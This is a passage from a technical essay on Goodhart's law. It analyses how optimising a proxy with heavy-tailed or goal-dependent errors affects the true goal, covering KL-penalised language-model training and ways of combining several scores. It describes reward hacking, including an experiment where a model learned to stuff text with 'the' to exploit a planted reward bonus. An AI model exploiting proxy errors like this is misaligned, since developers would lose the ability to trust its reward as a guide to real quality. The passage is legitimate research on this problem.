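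By Theorem 2, a small KL divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only a little. For a normal goal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 allows a change of at most 0.024 in either direction. So if the goal is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward while the average value of the goal barely changes. Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. A model can reproduce any desired distribution over texts by choosing each token with the right probability given what came before.

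None of these three theorems requires the error to be independent of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), the blog post behind this part of the paper, describes independence as the weakest part of the earlier work on thresholds. It also says nothing is guaranteed if the goal itself is heavy-tailed.

Theorem 4 is the positive result for KL penalties, and it does need independence, although its statement leaves this out. If the goal and the error are both light-tailed and the goal is unbounded, the average goal under the optimal policy rises without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero. There is a simple way to see why. The optimal policy multiplies each outcome's old probability by e^(M/β), up to a constant, and

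e^(M/β) = e^(G/β) · e^(ξ/β)

If G and ξ are independent, the factor with ξ has no effect on the distribution of G. The goal therefore improves exactly as much as if the developers had optimised it directly with the same β. The error only increases the policy's KL divergence.

This argument works only if e^(ξ/β) has a finite average, which for small β requires a tail lighter than every exponential. An exponentially distributed error meets the paper's definition of light-tailed but fails this condition. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, average quality approaches 0.58 as β falls to 1.73, and for smaller β no optimal policy exists. The theorem needs a slightly stricter assumption, similar to the one in Theorem 6.

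The bad result is also limited, because it proves that policies with huge rewards and an unimproved goal exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under a fixed penalty weight both the reward and the KL divergence will grow, which could allow the goal to improve. They are more pessimistic about training with a cap on KL divergence, based on a plausible but unproven argument about a toy model. In it, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the error and how extreme each exploit is. With a heavy tail, more extreme exploits add almost no KL divergence. Once the reward is large, lowering quality reduces it far less than exploiting less often does, so they expect the policy to give up quality.

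They produced the effect deliberately by training a small language model with one reward model's score as the true goal, then adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training adjusted its penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. The proxy reward eventually passed a billion, and the model wrote text stuffed with "the". Clipping the reward at some maximum would have prevented this. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary reward models have heavy-tailed errors, and the two they measured mostly looked light-tailed.

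Another remedy is to replace KL with a measure that is more sensitive to rare outcomes, such as the chi-squared divergence. This averages the squared ratio of new to old probabilities over the old policy's outcomes, then subtracts 1. In the example above it is about 100 million, while KL is 0.0003. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy with chi-squared divergence D can raise the average error by at most √D times the error's standard deviation, however heavy the tail, as long as the variance is finite. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved a similar guarantee in 2025 for proxies with a minimum correlation with the goal. The drawback is that the new policy can't make any outcome vastly more likely than it was, so this remedy works best when the old policy is already capable.

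### Weak, strong, benign and catastrophic

Researchers use different labels for these outcomes, and sometimes the same label for different ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify them mainly by the correlation among top candidates. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation goes to zero, strong when it becomes negative, and infinite when the expected goal goes to minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi also consider the average goal in their 2025 workshop paper, *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*. They reserve "strong" for cases where the average goal goes to its minimum, and "benign" is the mildest of their three labels.

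| Average goal under extreme selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises without limit (normal goal and error) | Very weak | No Goodhart effect | Success |
| Levels off (bounded goal, exponential error) | Weak | Not strong | No label |
| Rises, then returns to the unselected average (bounded goal, power-law error) | Strong | Not strong | Catastrophic |
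| Falls to the worst possible value | Infinite, if there is no worst value | Strong | Impossible if the error is independent |

"Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation has achieved nothing. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical sequel to the first blog post, proves that when the error is independent of quality, selection by threshold never gives a lower average quality than random selection. Among people with a particular error x, those who pass have quality of at least m − x, and removing the lowest values from a group can't reduce its average. Since this is true for every x, it is true of the selected group as a whole.

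The name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network completely losing an old skill while learning a new one. How bad the outcome is depends on the starting point. An employer who ends up with average applicants has wasted her interviews but can still run her business. A developer who hoped training would make a dangerous model safe, and gets a model no safer than before, has a bigger problem. Threshold selection can make the outcome worse than the starting point only if the error depends on the goal.

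### Applying the theorems to several proxies

Any fixed weighted sum of proxies is a single proxy, so these theorems apply to it if its combined error meets their conditions. Where a theorem assumes independence, the goal must be independent of all the errors together. This extension is an inference, because none of the papers proves a theorem about how the tails of several errors combine.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang do comment on averaging in their suggestions for future work. They point out that an average of independent errors is still as heavy-tailed as its heaviest component. For k independent errors with the same power-law tail, a very large average nearly always comes from one error that is k times larger still, so

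P(average error > t) ≈ k · P(ξ > kt) ≈ k^(1−α) · P(ξ > t)

With ten references and a tail index of 3, extreme errors become 100 times rarer, but the tail index is still 3. The employer can be more selective before the average quality of the selected group starts to fall. If quality is normal, though, that average will still return to the average of the whole pool as she becomes more selective still.

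She may also make matters worse by adding a proxy. Suppose nine of her scores have normal errors and the tenth has a power-law error, perhaps because a leaked answer key gives a few applicants absurdly high marks. As she selects more strictly, expected quality rises without limit if she uses only the nine, but eventually returns to the pool's average if she uses a plain average of all ten. Giving the tenth score a small positive weight delays this but doesn't prevent it, because multiplying a power-law error by a constant doesn't change its tail index.

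If charm is the heavy-tailed part and every score contains it in full, averaging doesn't make extreme errors rarer at all.

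## The view that the link between error and goal decides

According to a fourth view, the outcome of selection depends mainly on how the error is related to the goal. Most of the theorems about heavy tails assume that the two are independent, but the error is the proxy minus the goal and need not be independent of it. For example, interviewers may judge brilliant applicants more accurately than average ones, and weak applicants have more reason to exaggerate. A bad enough relationship can make selection fail even when every error has a light tail, and a heavy tail may do no harm if the relationship is favourable.

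### Light-tailed errors that defeat selection

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. Applicants' quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For applicants within one standard deviation of the average, the error is normal with a variance of 4, and for everyone else it is zero. An interviewer with these errors recognises very good and very bad applicants but is unreliable about the rest. The error averages zero at every level of quality and always has a light tail.

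If such an error were independent of quality, stricter selection would raise the quality of those selected without limit. In the example, however, nearly all the very high scores belong to middling applicants, because about one middling applicant in 740 has an error above 6, while only one applicant in a billion has a quality above 6.

The footnote gives zero, the average of all applicants, as the limit of average quality. The correct limit is 1, the top edge of the middling group, because the better members of that group need smaller errors. Average quality reaches 0.74 when the employer keeps the top third, drops to 0.31 at the top 3%, and then rises extremely slowly towards 1.

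A small change to the example does make the limit zero. If the error variance is instead 4/(1 + g²) for an applicant of quality g, interviews are least reliable for exactly average applicants, and scores have a correlation of 0.53 with quality. The table compares this error with an independent normal error that gives the same correlation.

| Share kept | Average quality, independent error | Average quality, error variance 4/(1 + g²) |
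|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Top 1% | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| Limit | None | 0 |

If the cutoff is a score of 6, an exactly average applicant has about a 13 in 10,000 chance of reaching it. An applicant one standard deviation better has only about a 2 in 10,000 chance, because her error has half the variance.

A KL penalty of weight β doesn't prevent this. If the error at quality g is normal with mean zero and variance v(g), averaging the optimal policy's factor of e^(M/β) over the error shows that the policy multiplies the probability of quality g by

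exp(g/β + v(g)/(2β²))

up to a constant. When v(g) is the same for everyone, the second term makes no difference and the policy favours high quality. When v(g) varies, the second term outgrows the first as β falls, so strong optimisation favours the quality at which the scores are least reliable.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold score eventually fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues because the error depended on the goal in some way. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked mostly light-tailed, and light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal should not make the score fall. They suggest that answers with large errors may activate features of the reward model that people dislike. This evidence for dependence is indirect, and they acknowledge that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than theirs, or that a better search might have found heavy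 tails in their own.

### When the worst candidates have the heaviest tails

If the error is independent of the goal, selection by threshold can at worst leave the average goal unchanged. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove (Theorem 6) that when the error depends on the goal, such selection can lower the average goal without limit, even if the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal.

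The goal in their example is never above zero, and its negative is exponentially distributed, so it has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Half the time, the error is a fixed negative amount. The other half, it follows a power law with tail index

3 + 1/(1 − g)

which is 4 for the best candidates (g = 0) and approaches 3 for the worst. The fixed amount printed in the proof is twice what a zero mean requires, but this doesn't affect the argument about the tail.

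To clear a high bar m, a candidate needs an error of at least m − g. The probability of such an error is roughly proportional to m^(−3) · m^(−1/(1 − g)), which is larger for worse candidates. But very bad candidates are also rare. If h = −g measures how bad a candidate is, the number of candidates of badness h who clear the bar is roughly proportional to

exp(−h − ln m/(1 + h))

The first term in the exponent reflects how rare such candidates are, and the second reflects how easily they clear the bar. The sum is largest at h = √(ln m) − 1, so the typical successful candidate gets worse without limit as the bar rises.

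This happens very slowly. Suppose the error has the same variance as the goal, which gives a correlation of 0.71. The top 3.5% then average about −0.3 on the goal, much better than the overall average of −1. If only one candidate in 80 million clears the bar, the average is −1.9, and at one in 10^21 it is −3.5. No employer will select that strictly. The theorem still matters because it shows that an error with zero mean and constant variance can make selection worse than choosing at random.

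Heavy-tailed errors can also be harmless when they depend on the goal. Suppose a test measures ability A exactly, and an employee's value is A − D, where D is the damage from rare accidents unrelated to ability. The test score is the proxy and the employee's value is the goal, so the error is D. This error may have a power-law tail, and the worst employees have the largest errors. But the test score doesn't depend on D, so selecting on it doesn't favour people who cause accidents, and each extra point of score adds a full point of expected value.

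El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss proxies like this, which have no long tail even though the goal does. They suggest that the harm from optimising them might depend mostly on whether the good or bad side of the goal has the heavier tail, though they call this somewhat speculative. In the accident example, the bad side has a much heavier tail, yet selection works perfectly well. A large error is dangerous only if it produces a high score by more than offsetting the lower quality that comes with it.

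### Normal goal and error

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* studies two cases in which goal and error depend on each other. In the first, they are jointly normal. Write a for the goal's variance, b for the error's variance and c for their covariance. Since M = G + ξ,

Cov(G, M) = a + c and Var(M) = a + b + 2c

As for any weighted sum of normal proxies, the slope of the expected goal is the covariance divided by the variance. With both variables measured from their means,

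E[G | M = m] = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m

The same slope applies to everyone above a very high threshold, because few of them exceed it by much.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a > b, meaning the goal varies more than the error, and this guarantees a positive slope. A covariance can't be larger in size than √(ab), so c is at least −√(ab). When a > b, √(ab) is less than a, so a + c is positive.

The condition is much stricter than necessary. The interview in the running example has a = 1 and b = 3, so it fails the condition, but its slope is positive for any c above −1. The slope is negative only if a + c, the covariance between proxy and goal, is negative. So if optimising the proxy lowers the goal in the normal case, the two were negatively correlated from the start, and the employer could have found this out from ordinary applicants.

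Majka and El-Mhamdi also conclude that a negative covariance between error and goal improves the expected goal. That is true under their condition if one compares candidates with the same score, but usually false if one compares equal shares of candidates. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5:

| Covariance of error and goal | Expected goal per point of score | Average goal of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
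| −0.3 | 0.78 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 2.18 |
| +0.3 | 0.62 | 2.39 |

A negative covariance compresses the scores, so any given high score is rarer and more impressive. A positive one exaggerates real differences in quality, which makes the ranking more accurate. The employer has a fixed number of jobs to fill, so only the last column matters to her.

### Exponential goal and power-law error

In the second case, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. The goal is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, so its lowest value is zero. Write η for the smallest possible error and α for the error's tail index. (The paper's shape parameter b equals α + 1.) For a candidate with goal g, the probability of an error above x is

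P(ξ > x | G = g) = exp(−g((x/η)^α − 1))

so a lower goal means larger errors. Averaging over all candidates gives P(ξ > x) = (η/x)^α, a power law. If α is above 1, the tail is light for any particular value of g above zero. It becomes heavy only in the whole population, because some candidates have a goal close to zero and can have enormous errors. If we take the candidates whose errors are in the top 0.1%, about 63% of them are also in the bottom 0.1% on the goal, and the figure is nearly the same for any smaller share.

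When m is very large, nearly all the candidates who clear the bar do so through an enormous error, which requires a tiny goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^α

This goes to zero faster when α is larger, meaning the error's tail is lighter. One would expect the opposite from the theorems that assume independence. It happens because a lighter tail makes an error of a given size rarer, so a candidate needs an even lower goal to have a good chance of such an error.

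However, the paper's appendix shows that the share of candidates who clear the threshold is also approximately (η/m)^α. In the limit, the average goal among those kept therefore equals the share kept, whatever the tail index. If the employer keeps one candidate in a billion, the average goal among those kept is about one billionth. The lighter tail is worse only if selection pressure is measured by the threshold rather than by the share kept.

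The limit also hides what happens at more realistic levels of selection. The following averages are for η = 1.

| Share kept | Average goal, tail index 3 | Average goal, tail index 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top 10% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Top 1% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.0004 | 4.1 |

At first, most high scores come from candidates with high goal values. The collapse begins when very large errors become more common than equally large goal values, and it begins later if the error has a lighter tail. Even if we measure pressure by the score threshold, the lighter tail is worse only at thresholds above about 28. One candidate in 20,000 scores that high if the tail index is 3, and one in 600,000 if it is 4. The comparison somewhat favours the lighter tail, because its errors also have a smaller variance when η is fixed. The proxy's initial correlation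 with the goal is 0.88 for a tail index of 4 and 0.65 for 3.

Those correlations are a less reliable guide than any in the normal case. Both are fairly high, yet neither indicates that the average value of the goal will eventually go to zero.

The paper's summary table lists "Strong Goodhart, worsening with tail lightness" as the result for light-tailed goals and heavy-tailed errors without independence. But the proof covers only this one link between goal and error, under which extreme selection drives the goal to its minimum. Other links give different results with the same exponential goal and power-law error. If goal and error are independent, the average goal under extreme selection returns to 1, the average of all candidates. If the best candidates always have the largest errors, the proxy ranks every candidate correctly and the average goal rises without limit.

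### Limited resources

Theorists chose the links in these examples to make a point. Limited resources can produce a harmful link without anyone choosing it.

Suppose an employee has ten hours a week to divide between making sales and helping existing customers, and her value to the firm is the hours she spends on sales multiplied by the hours she spends on help. At first she spends two hours on sales and four on help, and wastes the other four, so her value is 8. Her employer then starts rewarding sales. She moves her idle hours to sales, which raises her value to 6 × 4 = 24, so the proxy has worked very well up to this point. After that, each extra hour of sales takes an hour from help. Her value falls to 16 at eight hours of sales, 9 at nine hours and zero at ten.

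This decline begins when the slack runs out, because the employee can then raise the proxy only by giving up something else of value. It doesn't require random error or a heavy tail. Data from before the slack runs out can be very misleading. Energetic employees may do more of both tasks than lazy ones, so sales may predict value well until the employer starts rewarding sales.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) developed this idea for AI systems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a proxy covers only some of the attributes that people value, and optimising it takes resources away from the others. The approach was inspired by the economics of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that cannot specify everything the parties care about. Kwa and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to expect that extreme optimisation of an imperfect proxy can lower the goal.

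Economists had studied the same problem in employment. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines why many contracts specify a fixed wage when standard theory implies that people should be paid for results. The usual explanation was that performance pay exposes employees to risk. The paper's model can explain fixed wages even when an employer has good, objective measures of output and employees respond strongly to incentives. If an employee divides their hours between two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a strong reward for that task draws effort away from the other. A flat wage may then be better than a bonus based on an accurate measure. In the example above, the employer would prefer to pay no bonus than one that leads the employee to spend ten hours on sales.

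The number of proxies an employer uses matters less than what they cover. Adding a count of sales calls to a count of sales does nothing for customers who need help. Measuring both sales and help may still not be enough. If the employer awards two points for an hour of sales and one for an hour of help, the employee gets the most points by spending all ten hours on sales. To keep her working on both, the employer could reward the product of the two measures, so that an hour of sales earns nothing unless she also spends time on help.

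A harmful link can also arise when the system being optimised changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure is right about the user's original taste but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 random versions of the program, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version with the best measured score, 61,099, had a real score of only 986, while the best real score of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about practice, but it does show that a measure can correlate well with the goal across all versions and still fail for the one that optimisation picks.

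### Which assumptions are defensible

The obvious objection to this view is that it can explain almost any outcome unless it limits how the error may depend on the goal. Take a normal goal with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal error that averages zero at every quality g, and let the error variance be 4/(1 + (g − g₀)²). The correlation between proxy and goal is always above 0.44, and under extreme selection average quality tends to g₀. Since g₀ can be any number, these assumptions don't determine that limit. One could therefore use dependence to explain either a failure or a success equally well after the event.

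Applying this view requires deciding which assumptions about the link are believable. Independence is reasonable when the source of the error has nothing to do with the goal, as with an examiner's arithmetic mistakes. Kwa and colleagues think independence does not hold for reward models in practice. They also warn that intuitively obvious ways of weakening the assumption make the theorems false, and their footnote gives an example in which the error has zero mean. Joint normality allows dependence and still gives a clear answer, but we can check it only where there are data, whereas the conclusion concerns the extremes.

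Selecting the candidates who clear a bar can't bring their average below the pool's if a better candidate is always at least as likely to clear it as a worse one, because selection then shifts the group towards better candidates or leaves it unchanged. Independence implies this condition, since a better candidate can clear the bar with a smaller error and all errors come from the same distribution, but the condition also holds under many kinds of dependence. Raising the bar never lowers the average if, among the candidates who clear one bar, better ones are also always at least as likely to clear a higher one.

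The employer can think about these conditions concretely. She can ask whether any type of weak applicant gets top scores more often than good applicants do. Professional CV writers or a leaked test would be reasons for concern. She can also partly test this by hiring a few people at the stricter bar and seeing how they do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. A positive correlation in some earlier population is at best limited evidence. The paper adds that this doesn't mean every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always lowers the goal.

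Another approach is to restrict the optimiser instead of the error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures in bits how much information about the true reward goes into specifying a proxy. It argues that unless this number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe. But for any number of bits, there is a proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on present performance, provided that some of the policies an uninformed agent might choose are better than others. This result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, establishes only that a suitable proxy exists, whereas most users already have a proxy and want to know how hard they can safely optimise it.

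Like the theorems on tails, these single-proxy results apply to a weighted sum only if its combined error meets their conditions. Checking each proxy separately does not establish this. Suppose the employer averages ten scores, each with a normal error of variance 3 that is independent of quality. She could safely select on any one score, since average quality rises without limit as selection gets stricter. But suppose all applicants more than one standard deviation below average use the same coach, who raises or lowers all ten of an applicant's scores by the same amount, while the other applicants' ten errors are unrelated. Averaging then shrinks the errors of the other applicants but not of the coached ones. The top 0.5% by average score still have a mean quality of 1.9, but the top one in 40,000 have a mean quality of about zero, compared with 2.1 for equally strict selection on a single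 score. As selection on the average gets stricter still, mean quality falls towards −1.

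## Whether errors become extreme together, and which combining rules survive it

Averaging is only one way to combine scores. Suppose the employer has five interviewers, each of whom scores every applicant. She could rank applicants by the mean of the five scores, by the median, which is the third highest, or by the minimum, which gives every interviewer a veto. Each score is the applicant's quality plus an error, and quality is the same in all five, so

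median(G + ξ1, …, G + ξ5) = G + median(ξ1, …, ξ5)

and the same goes for the mean and the minimum. All three rules therefore produce a single proxy with a single combined error. The one-proxy theorems apply to it if quality is independent of the five errors together, though this is again an inference. The rules differ in how heavy a tail the combined error has, and that depends on whether the interviewers make their largest mistakes about the same applicants.

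### Five independent errors

Suppose the errors are independent, with mean zero and a power-law tail, so that P(ξ > t) = t^(−α) for t above about 2.

As noted earlier, a very large mean of k such errors nearly always comes from a single huge one. *Causal discovery in heavy-tailed models* (2019) calls this property max-sum equivalence. The mean therefore keeps a tail index of α:

P(mean > t) ≈ k^(1−α) · t^(−α)

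The median of an odd number k of errors exceeds t only when at least (k + 1)/2 of them do. For five errors, there are ten ways to choose the three that must be large, and each has probability t^(−3α). In general, the median's tail index is α(k + 1)/2. The minimum exceeds t only when all k errors do, which has probability t^(−kα), so its tail index is kα.

With α = 3 and t = 10, one interviewer makes an error that large about once in 1,000 applicants. The mean of five interviewers' scores has an error that large about once in 25,000 applicants, the median about once in 100 million, and the minimum once in 10^15.

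These figures favour the minimum, but they cover only overestimates. The minimum is unusually prone to underestimates, because one interviewer who badly misjudges an excellent applicant can get her rejected. It is also noisier than the mean when the errors are normal. If each error has a variance of 8 and quality has a variance of 1, the mean of five scores correlates 0.62 with quality, the median 0.55 and the minimum 0.47. An employer who expects normal errors should use the mean, because the other rules give up some accuracy to protect against heavy tails.

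### Errors that peak together

Taking the minimum or median protects against extreme errors only if they occur separately. Suppose that when one interviewer makes an extreme error, there is a limiting probability of 0.25 that all five do. The chance that the minimum exceeds 10 is then 0.25 × 0.001, or 2.5 in 10,000. That is 250 billion times more likely than with independent errors, and the minimum's tail index is 3 again. The median's index is also 3, because the median is large whenever all five errors are.

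The choice of rule hardly matters if the shared errors are the same size for all five interviewers and the remaining extreme errors are separate. The mean then exceeds 10 about 2.8 times in 10,000, compared with 2.5 for the median and the minimum.

The normal copula lies between these cases. For two errors, the index of the minimum is α/η, where η measures how fast joint extremes die out. This gives 2α for independent errors, α for errors with lasting dependence and 2α/(1 + ρ) for the normal copula. Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2023), in *On heavy-tailed risks under Gaussian copula*, work out the tails for any number of variables that have power-law distributions and a normal copula. When every pair has the same correlation ρ, the probability that at least i of them exceed t has a tail index of

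α · i/(1 + (i − 1)ρ)

apart from slowly changing factors. The fraction is the effective number of independent proxies from the variance calculation, with i in place of k. With α = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the median of five has an index of 4.5 and the minimum an index of 5. Adding interviewers can't raise the minimum's index above α/ρ, which is 6 here.

Das and Fasen-Hartmann also prove that in the limit the largest single errors behave as they would under independence. The mean therefore has the same index α and the same factor k^(1−α) under a normal copula as under independence, although the approximation becomes accurate more slowly.

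The next table gives each rule's tail index and the level that its combined error exceeds for one candidate in a million. A single interviewer's error has a tail index of 3 and exceeds 100 for one candidate in a million.

| Rule for five proxies | Independent errors | Normal copula, ρ = 0.5 | All five extreme together a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | index 3, error 34 | index 3, error somewhat above 34 | index 3, error 65 |
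| Median | index 9, error 6 | index 4.5, error 25 | index 3, error 63 |
| Minimum | index 15, error 2.5 | index 5, error 10 | index 3, error 63 |

With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.5, the median therefore gives much less protection, but the minimum still reduces the largest errors to a tenth of a single interviewer's.

The employer could know the tail-dependence coefficient λ for every pair of interviewers and still not know which column describes her case. Suppose λ is 0.25 for each of the ten pairs. When one interviewer's error is extreme, the other four might all be extreme a quarter of the time and none of them the rest of the time, as in the last column. Or exactly one of the other four might always be extreme with it, each equally often. Both cases give the same λ for every pair, but in the second, three errors are never extreme together in the limit, so the median keeps a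 lighter tail than any single error.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves a similar point about right and wrong answers. With three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair is independent. All three are wrong on a quarter of the questions if the number of wrong models on each question is always odd, but they are never all wrong if it is always even.

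Chen then measured joint failure for 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. A normal copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3%, and a Clayton copula, which allows a positive λ for joint failures, predicted only 2.6%. A positive λ is therefore not enough to explain the result. Chen attributes the excess to a group of problems that every model gets wrong, which no pairwise statistic can represent.

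The figure of 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 could have a wrong answer key, which would mark every correct model as wrong. As in the earlier panel studies, nobody searched for problems that all the models would get wrong. Still, the direction of the error should worry an employer, who may well underestimate joint failure if she estimates it from pairs of interviewers.

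### Does the central limit theorem remove heavy tails?

One suggested remedy for heavy-tailed errors is to average many independent ratings. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent errors with finite variance is approximately normal, and normal errors that are independent of quality do not prevent stronger selection from raising expected quality.

The theorem describes the centre of the distribution, however, and selection depends on the tail. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, give a formula due to Nagaev that covers both. For a large number k of independent errors with a power-law tail, mean zero, standard deviation σ and slightly more than a finite variance,

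P(mean > t) ≈ P(Z > t√k/σ) + k · P(ξ > kt)

where Z is standard normal. The first term is the central limit theorem, in which many moderate errors add up. The second is the chance that a single error is large enough by itself. The first falls faster than any power of t, so far enough out only the second matters.

For 100 independent ratings with the Student t errors used earlier (variance 3, tail index 3), the mean error has a standard deviation of 0.17. The normal term and the single-error term are equal at a mean error of about 0.56, or 3.2 standard deviations. Beyond that, a single bad rating is the more likely cause of the error. At a mean error of 1, the normal term is about 1 in 260 million and the single-error term is about 1 in 9,000.

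This is still a great improvement. If quality is normally distributed, the average quality of the applicants kept now peaks when the employer keeps roughly one in 30,000, compared with the top 7% for a single rating. Few employers are that selective. But the tail index remains 3, and a computer that searches millions of candidates could easily pass the peak.

Averaging works better if the number of ratings per candidate grows with the number of candidates. With n candidates, k ratings of each and errors with tail exponent α, the number of candidates whose mean error exceeds a fixed level is roughly proportional to n · k^(1−α). To keep that number steady, k must grow like n^(1/(α−1)), which for α = 3 is the square root of n. If the employer goes from 100 applicants to 10,000, she needs ten times as many ratings of each. With normal errors, k only has to grow like log n, so twice as many would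 be enough.

Averaging works less well when the errors have heavier tails. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite and, as Berger and colleagues explain, a single error always accounts for an unusually large sum. When α is 1 or less, the factor k^(1−α) is at least 1, so averaging doesn't make extreme errors any rarer.

Taking the median of the ratings suppresses extreme errors much better than averaging them, which people hope will work because of the central limit theorem. The median of k ratings has tail index α(k + 1)/2, which rises by α with every two ratings added. Its error still follows a power law for any fixed k, but with about 100 ratings the index would be so high that no realistic search would encounter errors large enough to matter. This requires the ratings to be independent, and opinions about the same applicant seldom are.

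### A candidate who fools every proxy

The following numbers are invented for illustration. One candidate in 1,000 has a goal value of −10 but scores 10 on every proxy. For everyone else, the goal is normal with a variance of 1, and each proxy adds an independent normal error with a variance of 8. Across all candidates, each proxy has a correlation of 0.28 with the goal. The table shows the expected goal value of the highest-scoring candidate.

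| Candidates searched | One proxy | Mean of five | Mean of five, if the bad candidate fools only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | −3.5 | −5.6 | 2.0 |

With ten candidates, there is only a 1% chance that any of them is bad. Averaging five proxies roughly doubles the expected goal value, because it ranks the ordinary candidates better.

With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one is bad is 63%. A single proxy is so noisy that an ordinary candidate sometimes scores above 10 by luck, so the search picks a bad candidate only 41% of the time. The average of five proxies is less noisy, and the best ordinary candidate typically averages only about 5.2, so a bad candidate wins whenever there is one. The two methods do equally badly at around 400 candidates, and with more candidates the average does worse.

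The final column is different because a candidate who fools only one proxy scores 10 on that proxy and −10 on the other four. This averages −6, so the candidate loses to almost anyone.

As with the rare frauds described earlier, the employer could not tell from correlations that the largest errors occur together. The errors of any two proxies correlate at only 0.05, and by the variance formula the five proxies are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones. Yet nearly all the errors in the top 0.1% belong to candidates who fool all five. A trial of 500 candidates would also miss the problem 61% of the time, because it would include none of these candidates.

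Neither the median nor the minimum helps, because both give 10 when all five scores are 10. The rules do differ when the candidate fools some of the proxies and the others correctly read −10:

| Proxies fooled | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | −10 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | −10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In a search of 1,000 candidates, the median fails once three proxies are fooled, but the mean usually doesn't fail until four are, because no score here goes above 10. If just one proxy could give the candidate a score of 100, the mean would be 12 and the candidate would win, while the median would still be −10. A single large error can therefore defeat the mean, whereas the median fails only if most proxies are fooled, and the minimum only if all of them are.

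Shared errors determine whether a candidate that fools every proxy is selected, but the harm from selecting it depends on how the errors are related to the goal. If the candidates that fool every proxy had an average goal value of 0 instead of −10, a search of 1,000 candidates would give an expected goal value of about 0.7 with either one proxy or the mean of five. That is much less than the 2.0 that five sound proxies would achieve, but no worse than choosing at random.

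An employer who knew all this could reject suspiciously high scores. Fewer than one in a billion ordinary candidates average 10 on five proxies, so anyone who does is almost certainly one of the bad candidates. None of the three combining rules can reject such candidates, because each always ranks a higher set of scores above a lower one.

### Why the amount of search matters

Limit theorems can sometimes distinguish between the combining rules. Suppose quality has a power-law tail with an index of 7 and each of the five errors has an index of 3, where a lower index means a heavier tail. If the errors are independent, their mean also has an index of 3. This is more than 1 below the index for quality, so the average quality of the selected items falls back to that of the whole pool as selection tightens. The median error has an index of 9, a lighter tail than quality's, so selecting on the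 median makes average quality rise without limit. If the errors instead have a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5, the index is 4.5 for their median and 5 for their minimum, and average quality falls back to that of the pool under the mean, the median and the minimum.

If quality is normally distributed, the theorems imply the same limit for every combination of rule and copula in the earlier table. Each combined error has a power-law tail, which is heavier than any normal tail, so as selection becomes stricter, the average quality of those selected returns to its value before selection, whether the tail index is 3 or 15. The limit therefore gives the employer no reason to prefer one rule to another, although the rules perform very differently in any search she could carry out.

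The level at which large combined errors become more common than equally large values of the goal gives a rough idea of the difference. With independent errors and a standard normal goal, one candidate in several hundred reaches this level under the mean, about one in 20,000 under the median, and one in several trillion under the minimum. If all five errors are extreme together a quarter of the time, the level falls within the top several percent of candidates under every rule.

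Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, supply some of the missing theory for a single proxy and best-of-n selection. Let Q(u) be the average goal of candidates whose score is at quantile u. The expected goal of the winner is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The weight n · u^(n−1) moves towards the top as n grows. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile.

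Gui and colleagues show that if two proxies have Q curves that differ only in the top fraction δ, their values of V can differ by at most the goal's range multiplied by 1 − (1 − δ)^n. A fault in the top thousandth can therefore change the result by at most 1% of the range when n is 10, 10% when n is 100 and 63% when n is 1,000. The illustration follows this pattern because one candidate in 1,000 is bad. A fault in the top δ has little effect until n is about 1/δ, so testing a combining rule on 100 candidates does not show how it will behave with 100,000.

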